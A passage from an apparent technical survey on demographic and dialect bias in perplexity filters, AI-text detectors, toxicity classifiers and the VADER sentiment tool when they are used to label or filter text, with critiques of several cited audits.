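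*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025), a test of four AI-text detectors by researchers at Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly, shows a similar pattern. One detector, ZipPy, uses how easily a text compresses as a rough proxy for perplexity. Its recall was between 13% and 26% for every demographic group of student essay writers, but between 95% and 99% for blog posts and short messages. The paper doesn't clearly explain how it calculated recall on human-written texts alone, so the percentages deserve little weight. But the difference between genres is many times larger than the differences between demographic groups.

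### Raw averages and outliers

A few extreme texts can dominate an average of raw perplexities. Suppose 99 texts have a perplexity of 50 and one has a perplexity of 500,000. The mean is about 5,050, which is far from the perplexity of any of the texts. Averaging the log-perplexities and converting the result back gives about 55. Log-perplexity also roughly followed a normal distribution in Al Ali and colleagues' corpus, which is why they preferred it.

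The choice between perplexity and its logarithm affects audits more than filters. Taking the logarithm doesn't change the order of the texts, so a filter that removes the top 5% removes the same texts with either measure. But when an audit compares two groups' mean perplexities, a few texts with very high perplexity may determine the result.

### The RedditBias audit

The audit of RedditBias by Zhang and colleagues has most of these problems. They calculated the perplexity labels with a six-layer version of GPT-2 they had fine-tuned on news, then averaged them over the comments that contained each group term. The largest gap in average perplexity, 24,143.86, was between "bride" and "jew". They estimated that neutral vocabulary would produce a range of about 1,200. They concluded that the model was responding to the group terms themselves, not just to the words around them.

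The audit can't support that conclusion because the comments weren't matched. RedditBias collected comments by searching for group terms together with negative attributes, so the comments about brides and Jews differ in most of their words. A matched test was possible, since the dataset lets researchers replace the group term in a comment, such as "gay" with "straight", and score it again.

The size of the gap also suggests outliers. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave every token equal probability would have a perplexity of 50,257. The survey's figures imply a mean of about 24,479 for "bride", nearly half of that, which is too high to be a typical score for readable English. If 99 out of 100 comments had a perplexity of 300, a single comment with a perplexity of about 2.4 million would produce this mean. Extreme scores are more likely in short texts, and comments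 in RedditBias have at most 150 characters. Most are probably shorter than the 50 tokens that Al Ali and colleagues skip.

Other results in the audit are also evidence against a simple effect of the group. Mean perplexity differs by 2,401.6 between comments with "jew" and comments with "jews", although both words refer to the same people. Comments with "black" averaged 6,945.6, while comments with an archaic slur for Black people averaged 686.2. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to word frequency and register, but a rare word should raise perplexity, and here the common word has the higher average.

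Some of the survey's figures contradict each other. It says the means for the gender terms range from 803.4 for "niece" to 8,424.4 for "mother", but it also gives a gap of 23,675.67 between "niece" and "bride", which would put "bride" at almost three times the maximum. The means for "black" and the slur differ by 6,259.4, but the survey gives the difference as 6,614.7. The audit is a good reason to distrust raw perplexity as a label, but 24,143.86 is not a usable estimate of annotation bias.

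### African American English scores higher

The evidence on dialect is more consistent. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's Gopher model, compared perplexity on two collections of tweets, one aligned with African American English and one with white Americans' English. The African American English collection had higher perplexity at every model size. Larger models predicted both collections better, but by about the same amount, so the gap didn't close.

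These collections came from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016), by Blodgett, Green and O'Connor. A statistical model estimated how likely each user was to use terms associated with African Americans, and the researchers took all tweets from users with a probability of at least 80%. They built the white-aligned collection the same way. This procedure selects users with distinctive vocabulary, which may make the gap larger than in a random sample of AAE speakers. The topics of the tweets may also differ.

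*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) uses parallel texts, which largely removes the difference in topic. Its researchers took 17,479 tweets from the same source and had a Gemini model translate them into standard American English (SAE). They split each version into an opening and a continuation, and measured the perplexity of the continuation under six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. These are the results on their test set when the opening and the continuation were in the same variety:

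| Model | AAE perplexity | SAE perplexity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Medium | 85.8 | 20.6 | 4.2 |
| Phi-4 | 123.9 | 26.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 82.8 | 23.3 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 142.8 | 28.1 | 5.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 133.4 | 56.3 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.7 | 15.5 | 4.4 |

When a sentence opened in AAE, all six models still assigned lower perplexity to the SAE continuation than to the AAE one. The mismatch should have raised the SAE continuation's perplexity, because joining halves from two versions of a sentence sometimes repeats or omits a word where they meet. The bias toward SAE was strongest in sentences with constructions such as "ain't nobody", where AAE uses two negatives to express one negation.

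Part of the gap may come from machine authorship rather than dialect. People wrote the AAE tweets, but Gemini wrote the SAE versions, and machine-written text usually has low perplexity. In the Czech study, the human-written training texts had about three times the perplexity of their GPT-4o counterparts. The effect is probably smaller here because a translation follows its source more closely than newly generated text does, but it could still account for some of the ratios in the table. Gemini also translated the SAE versions back into AAE. Comparing these back-translations with the SAE versions would give a fairer estimate of the effect of dialect, since Gemini wrote both.

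Even so, both studies found higher perplexity for AAE than for standard English in every model they tested. A filter that keeps only low-perplexity text will therefore tend to remove more AAE. A threshold also can't be carried over from one model to another. In the table, a limit of 100 is above the average AAE perplexity for three of the models and below it for the other three.

### Non-native English scores lower

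AI-text detectors can mistake human writing with low perplexity for AI text. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English proficiency exam, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones, according to the published figures that Al Ali and colleagues cite. (The preprint has 61.2% and 5.2%.) The seven detectors unanimously flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, which had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

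To test whether word choice was responsible, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. Perplexity rose and the average flag rate fell to 11.8%. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, perplexity fell and the flag rate rose to 56.7%. Most of the content stayed the same, so the experiments help isolate the effect of word choice. However, the flags on the rewritten essays aren't simply false positives, since ChatGPT chose some of the words. The detectors flagged the TOEFL essays less often after a machine had edited them, so they were measuring style rather than origin.

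The same study examined abstracts from 1,574 accepted papers at a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English isn't the native language had lower perplexity than the others (p = 0.035), though a country is only a rough guide to an author's first language.

Later work has found a similar disparity in detection. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review focused on medical students, reports median false-positive rates of 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native speakers across six experiments. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a comparison of sixteen systems that flagged English learners' essays more often. It also argues that part of such a gap may come from the conditions under which a group usually writes, because heavily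 regimented writing resembles machine text. This objection applies to Liang and colleagues' comparison, since exam candidates and eighth-graders differ in age, task and setting as well as first language. *Style as a Confound* (2026) addresses the problem by comparing original and edited versions of the same non-native academic texts, which keeps the author and content constant.

### Non-native Czech scores higher

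Al Ali and colleagues repeated the perplexity comparison in Czech with 450 essays by non-native students and 450 by native schoolchildren. The non-native essays had higher log-perplexity (3.48 against 3.19), a highly significant difference. Al Ali and colleagues also scored Liang and colleagues' English essays with the same model, and the non-native essays again had lower log-perplexity (2.50 against 2.99), so the choice of scoring model doesn't explain the contrast between Czech and English.

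They attribute this to two features of non-native writing that have opposite effects. A limited vocabulary makes words easier to predict and lowers perplexity, while grammar errors raise it. Suppose that in a 100-token essay, simple vocabulary lowers the average log-perplexity by 0.2 and each error raises it by 0.04. With five errors, the effects cancel out. Ten errors give a net increase of 0.2, and three give a net decrease of 0.08. Czech words have many more endings than English words, which creates more opportunities for error and may be why errors had the larger effect in Czech.

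The table uses the study's means and standard deviations to estimate whose essays different filters would remove. It assumes normal distributions and uses two invented thresholds. A detector flags essays that score below 2.5, and a fluency filter removes essays that score above 4.0.

| Essays | Mean log-perplexity (SD) | Flagged by the detector | Removed by the fluency filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech, non-native | 3.48 (0.57) | 4% | 18% |
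| Czech, native | 3.19 (0.49) | 8% | 5% |
| English, non-native | 2.50 (0.39) | 50% | under 0.1% |
| English, native | 2.99 (0.44) | 13% | 1% |

The detector harms non-native writers more in English but native writers more in Czech. The fluency filter has the reverse effect in each language. Non-native status alone therefore doesn't predict which kind of filter will harm a group.

Proficiency matters as well as language. Essays by 29 highly proficient non-native writers of Czech averaged 2.97, well below the main group's 3.48 and not significantly different from the 2.85 of native students aged 16 to 18. But if we compare the proficient writers with the younger native group, as Liang and colleagues compared exam candidates with eighth-graders, the non-native essays score lower than the native ones, which averaged 3.19. Part of that difference may arise because the proficient writers' essays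 were longer. Still, the choice of native comparison group can reverse the apparent direction of the bias.

Al Ali and colleagues also tested three kinds of Czech detector: a simple word-frequency classifier, a fine-tuned language model and a commercial product. They found no systematic bias against non-native writers. The word-frequency classifier wrongly flagged 8.7% of the non-native essays and 6.2% of the native ones. This difference isn't statistically significant, but its 95% interval runs from about −1 to +6 percentage points, so a moderate bias remains possible. The same classifier flagged 80.2% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so it was useless for academic text even though its error rates for the two groups of essay writers were similar.

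Some researchers conclude that current detectors work without relying on perplexity. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) finds instead that detectors trained on examples of human and machine text largely measure how typical a text is, much as detectors based directly on a language model's probabilities do. A detector that never calculates perplexity can therefore still depend on something close to it, and only a test on human-written texts from each group of writers will show whether it is biased.

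### Autistic writing

Low perplexity doesn't account for every disparity in AI-text detection. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they adjusted for length, perplexity and other features, the odds of being flagged were 1.25 times as high for posts from the forums for autistic people.

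The posts from the autism forums were shorter on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often. Chambers and Kelley therefore repeated the test on about 33,000 posts, each cut to exactly 300 words. The detector flagged 1.7% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.2% of those from the general forums, and the odds ratio rose to 1.50. In both tests, perplexity in the autism forums was about the same as in the general forums or slightly higher, so perplexity can't explain why the detector flagged posts from the autism forums more often.

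The difference is about five posts in a thousand, and it comes from one old detector. The forum also doesn't reliably show whether an author is autistic. Some people who post in autism forums aren't, and some autistic people post in general forums, which would tend to shrink the measured gap. Some posts may also have been machine-written, and a gap of this size could appear if one group of forums had a larger share of them. The result is a reason to test newer detectors on writers whose diagnosis is known, not an estimate of how often detectors misclassify autistic people.

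### Checks before using perplexity

Zhang and colleagues recommend standardising group terms before scoring, calibrating the model on balanced text, having people relabel the data, and reporting word frequencies beside the scores. Human labels are the most useful because they show whether perplexity tracks the construct at all. Standardising terms helps only if the real pipeline does it too; otherwise the audit misses a bias that remains in the pipeline. Adjusting the model may not be enough, since an intervention designed to reduce the preference for standard English lowered AAE perplexity by only 3.5% to 13.3% in the 2026 dialect audit.

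Before using perplexity as a label or filter, a pipeline's builder should:

- Compare it with human labels. RedditBias has about 11,800 comments that people labelled as biased or not, so an auditor could calculate perplexity's AUC for telling them apart. If it is close to 0.5, perplexity is useless as a label for that property.
- Record the model, its tokeniser and the treatment of short and long texts, then repeat the scoring with a model from another family. If the second model would remove very different texts, the filter depends heavily on an arbitrary choice.
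- Plot log-perplexity for each group and read the texts at both extremes. Twenty texts from each end are often enough to reveal encoding errors, foreign words or fragments that would distort a mean.
- Compare groups within the same domain and similar length. For texts of at least a few hundred tokens, leave out the first 50 predictions.
- If the test uses parallel texts, make sure that people wrote both versions or that the same machine did.
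- Calculate each group's flag rate separately for the upper and lower limits if the filter has both. A filter like SynthCoder's, which removes 5% at each end, could remove mostly one group at the top and another at the bottom, and their total flag rates might still be equal.

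## Toxicity classifiers as labels

A toxicity classifier learns from texts that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. It also learns any disparity between groups in those examples, whether that disparity comes from the texts the developers collected or from the people who labelled them.

### How a classifier learns a group disparity

Identity words can raise the score even if every training label is correct. Abusive comments often name the group they attack, so words like "gay" and "Muslim" turn up disproportionately in toxic examples. Suppose a simple classifier adds up a weight for each word to get the log-odds that a text is toxic, and takes the weight of a mention of homosexual people straight from Borkan and colleagues' figures (28% toxic, against 8% overall):

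weight = log(0.28/0.72) − log(0.08/0.92) ≈ 1.5

This multiplies the odds by about 4.5. A sentence that would score 0.03 without the mention now scores 0.12, and one that would score 0.20 scores 0.53, which crosses a threshold of 0.5. A trained classifier would probably give the mention less weight, because insults in the same comments account for part of their toxicity. A modern classifier can also use context to recognise "I am gay" as harmless, but only if its training data contain enough harmless sentences of that kind.

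Dixon, Li and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018) and proposed synthetic test sentences to measure it. "I am gay" became the standard example of a sentence that toxicity classifiers wrongly flag. Jigsaw later greatly reduced the effect in Perspective, at least on template sentences with the word "homosexual", but other developers can easily reproduce it in their own classifiers. In 2022, Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier on labels from raters who were neither African American nor LGBTQ, and it still had trouble ranking harmless sentences with "gay", "queer", "homosexual" or "Muslim" below toxic sentences without those words.

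Annotators also introduce errors when they misread a dialect or a reclaimed word, a former slur that members of the group now use among themselves. Both annotators and classifiers usually see only the text, without its author or the surrounding conversation. The same word can be an insult between strangers and a greeting between friends, and the classifier has to score it without the context that separates these uses. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2021 study in which a widely used toxicity scorer rated the accounts of many prominent drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The study's researchers attributed this partly to mock insults, which drag queens use to build solidarity and cope with hostility.

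### African American English in the training labels

The best-known evidence on dialect comes from Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. They estimated the dialect of each tweet from its vocabulary in two widely used labelled datasets, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000. The estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller dataset and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the larger one.

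They then trained a classifier on each set. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first classifier flagged 46.3% of those in AAE and 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The second wrongly labelled 26.0% and 4.5% as abusive. On a separate collection of tweets by users who had reported their race, the first classifier gave tweets by African Americans an average 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white users.

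None of these comparisons used matched texts. The makers of the smaller set found tweets by searching for terms from a hate speech database, and three-quarters of the tweets in the set are labeled "offensive". Such a search picks out AAE tweets that contain reclaimed slurs, so AAE would correlate with "offensive" even if annotators treated both dialects alike. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) makes the related point that a classifier can learn and amplify a link between AAE and abuse even from perfect labels. Zhang and colleagues cite the smaller set as a case of annotation bias and describe its AAE and standard-English tweets as having parallel meanings, although nobody had matched them.

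Sap and colleagues also tested the annotators directly, with 1,351 tweets from the two sets. One group of workers saw only the text. Another group also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third was asked to consider the author's likely race. Workers in the first group said that 42.5% of the AAE tweets could offend someone. The share fell to 33.1% with the dialect information and 30.1% with the prompt about race. Because the tweets were the same in every group, differences in content can't explain the drop.

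The experiment doesn't show which answers were right. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have held back a judgement they thought would look prejudiced. Still, the experiment is good evidence that annotators label more AAE tweets as offensive when they don't know the dialect.

### The 2025 test of toxic-bert

Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a free classifier trained on comments Jigsaw released for a public competition. He used it to score 10,000 tweets that a dialect model had assigned to AAE with a probability above 80%, and 10,000 that it had assigned to white-aligned English, which he calls Standard American English.

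| Label | AAE mean | White-aligned mean | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.279 | 0.148 | 0.131 | 1.9 |
| Obscene | 0.186 | 0.077 | 0.109 | 2.4 |
| Insult | 0.117 | 0.043 | 0.074 | 2.7 |
| Identity hate | 0.046 | 0.005 | 0.041 | 8.7 |
| Threat | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 1.3 |

Ghimire gives the ratios for toxicity and identity hate as 1.8 and 8.8. The identity hate ratio is large mainly because the white-aligned mean is close to zero. The difference in mean identity hate scores is 0.041, less than a third of the difference for toxicity. The toxicity scores are also skewed. The median AAE tweet scored only about 0.05, so a minority of tweets with high scores produced most of the gap.

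These tweets weren't comparable either, since they differ in topic and vocabulary and nobody labelled them for toxicity. Ghimire reports a higher false-positive rate for AAE at every threshold between the extremes, but he assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, so he measured a difference in flag rates. He attributes the difference to the rarity of AAE in the training data, but rarity alone wouldn't explain why unfamiliar language gets higher scores rather than lower ones. A link between AAE and toxic labels, like the one Sap and colleagues found, would explain the higher scores.

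Ghimire also gives one matched example, in which a sentence about a Christian man pointing a gun at a woman scored 0.68 and the same sentence about a Muslim man scored 0.90. A threshold of 0.7 would flag only the second. A single pair can't show how large the effect usually is.

Ghimire's recent test used an older classifier and did not include the successor its makers now recommend. Evidence on newer systems comes from HateCheck, a set of short test cases for hate-speech detectors. In its original 2021 trial, four models, two of them commercial, correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs. Sabadin and colleagues ran a small version of Qwen3Guard, a guardrail model from 2025, on the same test cases. It did better than the 2021 models but still wrongly flagged 52% of these sentences.

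### The StereoSet audit

StereoSet is a collection of crowdworkers' sentences about gender, race, religion and professions. Zhang and colleagues scored a random sample of 1,000 items with Perspective. Mean toxicity was 0.242 for religion, 0.220 for race, 0.180 for gender and 0.148 for professions. The gap between religion and professions was statistically significant (p < 0.001), and the survey concludes that Perspective penalises mentions of religion "even in neutral phrasing".

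The audit doesn't support this conclusion, because the sentences differ in much more than the group they mention. Crowdworkers received a word such as "Arab" or "doctor" and wrote a context for it, with one continuation that expressed a stereotype, one that contradicted it and one that made no sense. Stereotypes about Muslims are often about violence, while those about doctors tend to be much milder, so a careful human rater might well give the religion items higher scores too. Religion also makes up only 3.8% of StereoSet, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 38 religion items, drawn from 12 target terms.

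The survey also found that sentences expressing a stereotype had the highest mean toxicity, 0.224. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a sign that Perspective overrates harmless sentences, but the same objection applies. Without human toxicity ratings, the high scores could equally mean that stereotypes are often insulting. A fair test would compare scores for the same StereoSet sentence with "Muslim" and with "Christian". The survey did compare matched sentences from WinoBias and Winogender, which varied only gender, and found toxicity gaps close to zero.

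### German, Hindi and other languages

Comparisons between languages have an advantage over comparisons between dialects because a translation should keep the meaning. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) scored German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines with Perspective, machine-translated them into English and scored them again. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. On average, a moderator who scored the German originals would have removed four times as many tweets as one who scored the translations.

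Machine translation can soften insults, so Nogara and colleagues repeated the comparison with Italian tweets. In a random sample, the median German tweet scored 0.085 higher than its translation, while the median Italian tweet scored 0.006 lower. Translation alone is therefore unlikely to explain the German result. A few exact values also accounted for more than 10% of all scores for tweets from German-speaking countries, and neither letters such as "ä" nor particular words explained these spikes. The spikes point to a technical fault in the model rather than a prejudice it learned from annotators, but a pipeline that used these scores as labels would have been unfair to German speakers either way.

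The developers of the multilingual language model Aya translated sentences with harmless openings from RealToxicityPrompts into 13 languages, then split the translations to get new openings. *Aya Model* (2024) reports 5% more openings scored as toxic in German, Hindi, Korean and Portuguese than in the other languages. Some of these higher scores may be correct, because word order differs between languages and an insult from the second half of an English sentence can end up in the first half of its Korean translation.

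*From One to Many* (2024) avoids this problem by using 50 complete hateful sentences. German and Portuguese translations had the highest average scores, and 34 of the 50 sentences scored higher in Portuguese than in English. The study checked the Portuguese translations by hand. It also included Hindi but doesn't single it out, so the evidence is weaker for Hindi than for German.

If a scorer is too harsh on a whole language, developers can shift its scores. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes translation systems for 1,600 languages, does this with a toxicity classifier called OmniTOX. Its developers score professionally written, non-toxic sentences in each language and subtract that language's average:

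adjusted score = z − μₗ

Here z is the classifier's raw output on the log-odds scale and μₗ is its average for language l. This removes a constant shift like the one in German but leaves the order of texts within a language unchanged, so it can't help if the classifier ranks harmless texts above toxic ones.

### Missed hate and the limits of a threshold

A scorer that flags too many harmless texts about a group can also miss attacks on the same group. Sabadin and colleagues tested for both errors in eleven languages, using HateCheck and its multilingual version. The harmless cases resemble hate speech on the surface, for example because they name a group or quote an insult in order to reject it. The hateful cases are implicit, with no slurs, swear words or explicit insults. These are the percentages of harmless cases flagged and of implicit hate missed in three of the languages:

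| System | English: flagged / missed | German: flagged / missed | Romanised Hindi: flagged / missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7 / 60.7 | 30.6 / 83.4 | 0.0 / 100.0 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8 / 42.1 | 51.8 / 40.0 | 57.7 / 18.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2 / 8.6 | 31.0 / 15.9 | 19.9 / 77.1 |
| PolyGuard | 60.7 / 0.7 | 65.4 / 5.5 | 56.7 / 40.0 |

A program that flagged 30% of texts at random would wrongly flag about 30% of the non-hateful texts and miss about 70% of the hateful ones, so its two error rates would add up to about 100%. The toxicity classifier's error rates add up to 94% in English, barely better than chance, and those of both guardrail models add up to about 97% in romanised Hindi (Hindi written in Latin letters).

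Raising the threshold flags fewer harmless texts but misses more hate. Changing it can improve the balance only if hateful texts tend to score higher than harmless ones. PolyGuard has an AUC of 0.87 in English, so a higher threshold would probably avoid flagging many harmless texts while missing only modestly more hate. In romanised Hindi its AUC is 0.54, and no threshold would work well. The texts are readable enough, since individual native speakers averaged 92% accuracy across the harmless and hateful cases.

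Using a single threshold for all languages is also a problem because the toxicity classifier's scores differ by language. Harmless cases typically scored 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the classifier is therefore much more likely to flag harmless texts in Portuguese than in French. Implicit hate is more likely to get through in French, where the classifier missed 54.3% of it, than in Portuguese, where it missed 24.6%.

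Both errors can depend on the same words. The word list detected little implicit hate, and did so largely through terms such as "gay" and "black", which also caused many of its false positives. Removing these terms would reduce false positives but increase missed hate. Adding more words had the opposite effect. In English, missed hate fell from 60.7% to 45.7%, but flagged harmless cases rose from 52.7% to 70.2%.

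These tests are harder than ordinary moderation, so the percentages don't apply to typical posts. The harmless and hateful cases aren't matched pairs. The guardrail models were also designed to check requests to chatbots rather than social media posts. The study's three authors all have ties to a company that sells an alternative kind of detector, although they used public data and didn't test the company's product.

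Human labels are one possible source of missed hate. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) asked 857 American adults to rate eight social groups on traits such as intelligence, and then to label 56 posts that mentioned those groups. Participants gave a group's posts 3% more hate labels for each extra point of perceived competence on an eight-point scale, so people may overlook attacks on groups they consider less competent. The effect is small, and it may be weaker for clear cases because the researchers chose posts on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

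### Bias or profanity?

Some of the gap between AAE and other English may reflect swearing. In Ghimire's test, the difference in the "obscene" score was almost as large as the difference in toxicity. If the AAE tweets did contain more profanity, were their higher toxicity scores wrong? The answer depends on what "toxic" is meant to cover, as this invented example shows. A scorer flags every tweet that is either hostile or profane:

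| | AAE tweets | Other tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hostile | 50 | 50 |
| Friendly but profane | 200 | 80 |
| Flagged | 250 | 130 |
| False-positive rate if only hostility is toxic | 21% | 8% |
| False-positive rate if profanity is also toxic | 0% | 0% |

The scorer is clearly biased under the narrower definition of toxicity, and even under the broader one, where it makes no mistakes, it flags nearly twice as many AAE tweets. A children's website might have good reason to use the broader definition, but a company collecting text to train a language model would need to explain why a friendly greeting should be penalized for containing a swear word.

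Sap and colleagues explicitly assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and add that checking this would require a deep understanding of the social norms around profanity. If this assumption holds, any gap in average scores between dialects is bias, but someone who rejects it can accept the same measurements and attribute the gap to the tweets' content. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) likewise treats the link between AAE and high toxicity scores as a bias that suppresses Black authors' speech.

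Jigsaw's definitions favour the narrower view, in which profanity isn't automatically toxic. The rating task that Goyal and colleagues used has one question about profanity, meaning swear words, and another about toxicity, meaning comments likely to make people leave a discussion. Sap and colleagues report that Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and the African American English (AAE) sentence "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%. Speakers of AAE understand both as harmless, but strangers on a news site might find the second one rude. Whether a comment is toxic under Jigsaw's definition therefore depends on who is in the discussion.

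Some evidence suggests that profanity isn't the whole explanation. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, annotators labelled the same tweets, swear words included, as offensive less often when they knew the dialect. The four models in the original HateCheck trial handled harmless profanity almost perfectly but failed on reclaimed slurs, which suggests that the main problem is words whose meaning depends on the speaker.

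Other evidence also suggests that dialect isn't the whole explanation. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* trained classifiers to ignore signs of AAE, but this reduced false positives on AAE by only 2.2 to 3.2 percent. The drop would probably have been larger if dialect alone had caused the errors, although the method may have left some of the dialect signal in place.

A test could separate the two causes by using parallel texts with the same swear words in both versions, or AAE tweets with no swear words or slurs. A builder can also avoid part of the dispute by storing separate labels for hostility and profanity, so later users can decide which matters for their purpose.

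### Raters from the affected group

If outsiders misread a group's language or overlook attacks on the group, its members might give better labels. Goyal and colleagues tested this by comparing three pools of raters (African American, LGBTQ and neither). Each pool gave five ratings, on a four-point scale, to each of 25,500 comments from news sites.

Overall, raters outside both groups had about 4% lower odds of calling a comment toxic than LGBTQ raters, and did not differ significantly from African American raters. For threats, their odds were 18% lower than those of LGBTQ raters and 29% lower than those of African American raters. On insults, they were slightly stricter than African American raters. Candidates for all three pools had to pass a test with set answers, which may have made their ratings more alike.

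Small average differences between rater pools can hide disagreement in both directions. For about 12% of comments, the African American or LGBTQ pool's average toxicity rating was at least one point away from that of the pool outside both groups. About 71% of these comments mentioned an identity, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools agreed exactly. For example, most raters outside both groups called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, but none of the LGBTQ raters did. Conversely, every LGBTQ rater, but no one in the other pool, rated as toxic a remark that homosexuality deviates from normal behaviour.

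With only five raters in each pool, chance also produces large differences. If ratings of the same comment have a standard deviation of one point, two pools from the same population will differ by at least one point on about 11% of comments, or about 5% if the standard deviation is 0.8. The 12% should therefore be compared with a baseline, such as how often two random halves of a larger pool disagree by that much. Chance can't easily explain why the disagreements involve identity so often, but comments about identity may be harder to judge.

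Goyal and colleagues then trained a classifier on each pool's labels. On HateCheck, the AUC was 0.792 with LGBTQ raters' labels, 0.746 with labels from raters outside both groups and 0.709 with African American raters' labels. On the news comments, the order was reversed, with AUCs of 0.869, 0.903 and 0.914 respectively. The African American raters' labels improved the ranking of harmless sentences with the word "Muslim" but worsened it for those with "gay" and "queer". Raters from one group thus don't necessarily produce better labels for another. Other people labeled the test sets, so a low AUC can mean that the raters disagreed with those people rather than that the classifier is worse.

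These comments were mostly about African Americans or LGBTQ people, and the researchers didn't select them for dialect. The best evidence on AAE itself is a later study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), in which 641 people rated 15 posts, five of them in AAE without vulgar words or anti-Black content. Black and white participants didn't differ significantly in how offensive they found these five (d = 0.14). Only about 83 participants were Black, so a difference of up to about 0.37 standard deviations remains plausible.

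Political views were a better predictor. In a second experiment with 571 posts and 173 participants, conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. Participants who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive. Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of those participants and at 0.17 with the ratings of everyone else, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

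Hiring annotators by race alone is not a reliable way to correct labels for African American English, because not every African American speaks it, and people who do can disagree about a word. A builder who needs such labels should recruit people who know the dialect, tell them where each text comes from, and keep their individual ratings so that a majority vote doesn't erase the disagreement.

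## Sentiment and regard tools as labels

A text can present a group unfavourably without being toxic, so researchers also score texts for sentiment. Some sentiment tools add up values from a word list, and others are trained on labelled examples. Both kinds can give a sentence a lower score just because it names a particular group.

### How VADER scores a sentence

VADER combines a word list with a few rules. For *VADER*, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) had ten crowdworkers rate each of more than 9,000 words, abbreviations and emoticons from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). Each entry's valence is its mean rating. They kept about 7,500 entries, leaving out those with a mean of zero or very scattered ratings. "Good" has a valence of 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. A word that isn't on the list counts as zero.

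The program then adjusts the valences. These are the main rules in the code by Hutto, Klein and colleagues (2021) for NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing:

- A negation such as "not" among the three preceding words multiplies the valence by −0.74.
- "Very" just before a word moves its valence 0.293 further from zero, and "slightly" moves it 0.293 closer.
- Capital letters move the valence 0.733 further from zero, unless the whole text is in capitals.
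- "But" halves the valences before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5.
- Each exclamation mark, up to four, moves the total 0.292 further from zero.

The sum of the adjusted valences, s, becomes a score between −1 and +1:

score = s / √(s² + 15)

For "not good", s is 1.9 × −0.74, or about −1.41, which gives a score of −0.34. Hutto and Gilbert set the cut-offs at −0.05 and +0.05 and label texts between them neutral.

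Some words on the list also describe groups of people. The following minimal pairs use the published valence for "good" and an assumed valence of −2 for "poor".

| Sentence | s | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student from a rural family wrote a good essay. | 1.9 | 0.44 | Positive |
| A student from a poor family wrote a good essay. | −0.1 | −0.03 | Neutral |
| A student from a rural family went home. | 0 | 0 | Neutral |
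| A student from a poor family went home. | −2 | −0.46 | Negative |

The crowdworkers rated words without any context, so "poor" has the same valence in "poor family" as in "poor quality". This may also explain part of the −0.43 sentiment gap that Zhang and colleagues found for the socioeconomic pairs in CrowS-Pairs.

In its original test, VADER sorted tweets into positive, neutral and negative more accurately than individual human raters did (F1 of 0.96 versus 0.84). But a tool can be accurate on tweets in general and still be wrong about the few that mention poverty. The word list is a plain text file, so a builder can search it for group terms before using the tool. The file also contains all ten ratings for each word, but the program uses only the mean, according to vaderSentiment's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions*.

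### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

A trained sentiment model can learn similar associations even though it has no fixed word list. If tweets that mention men are more often angry than tweets that mention women, the model may predict more anger for any sentence about a man.

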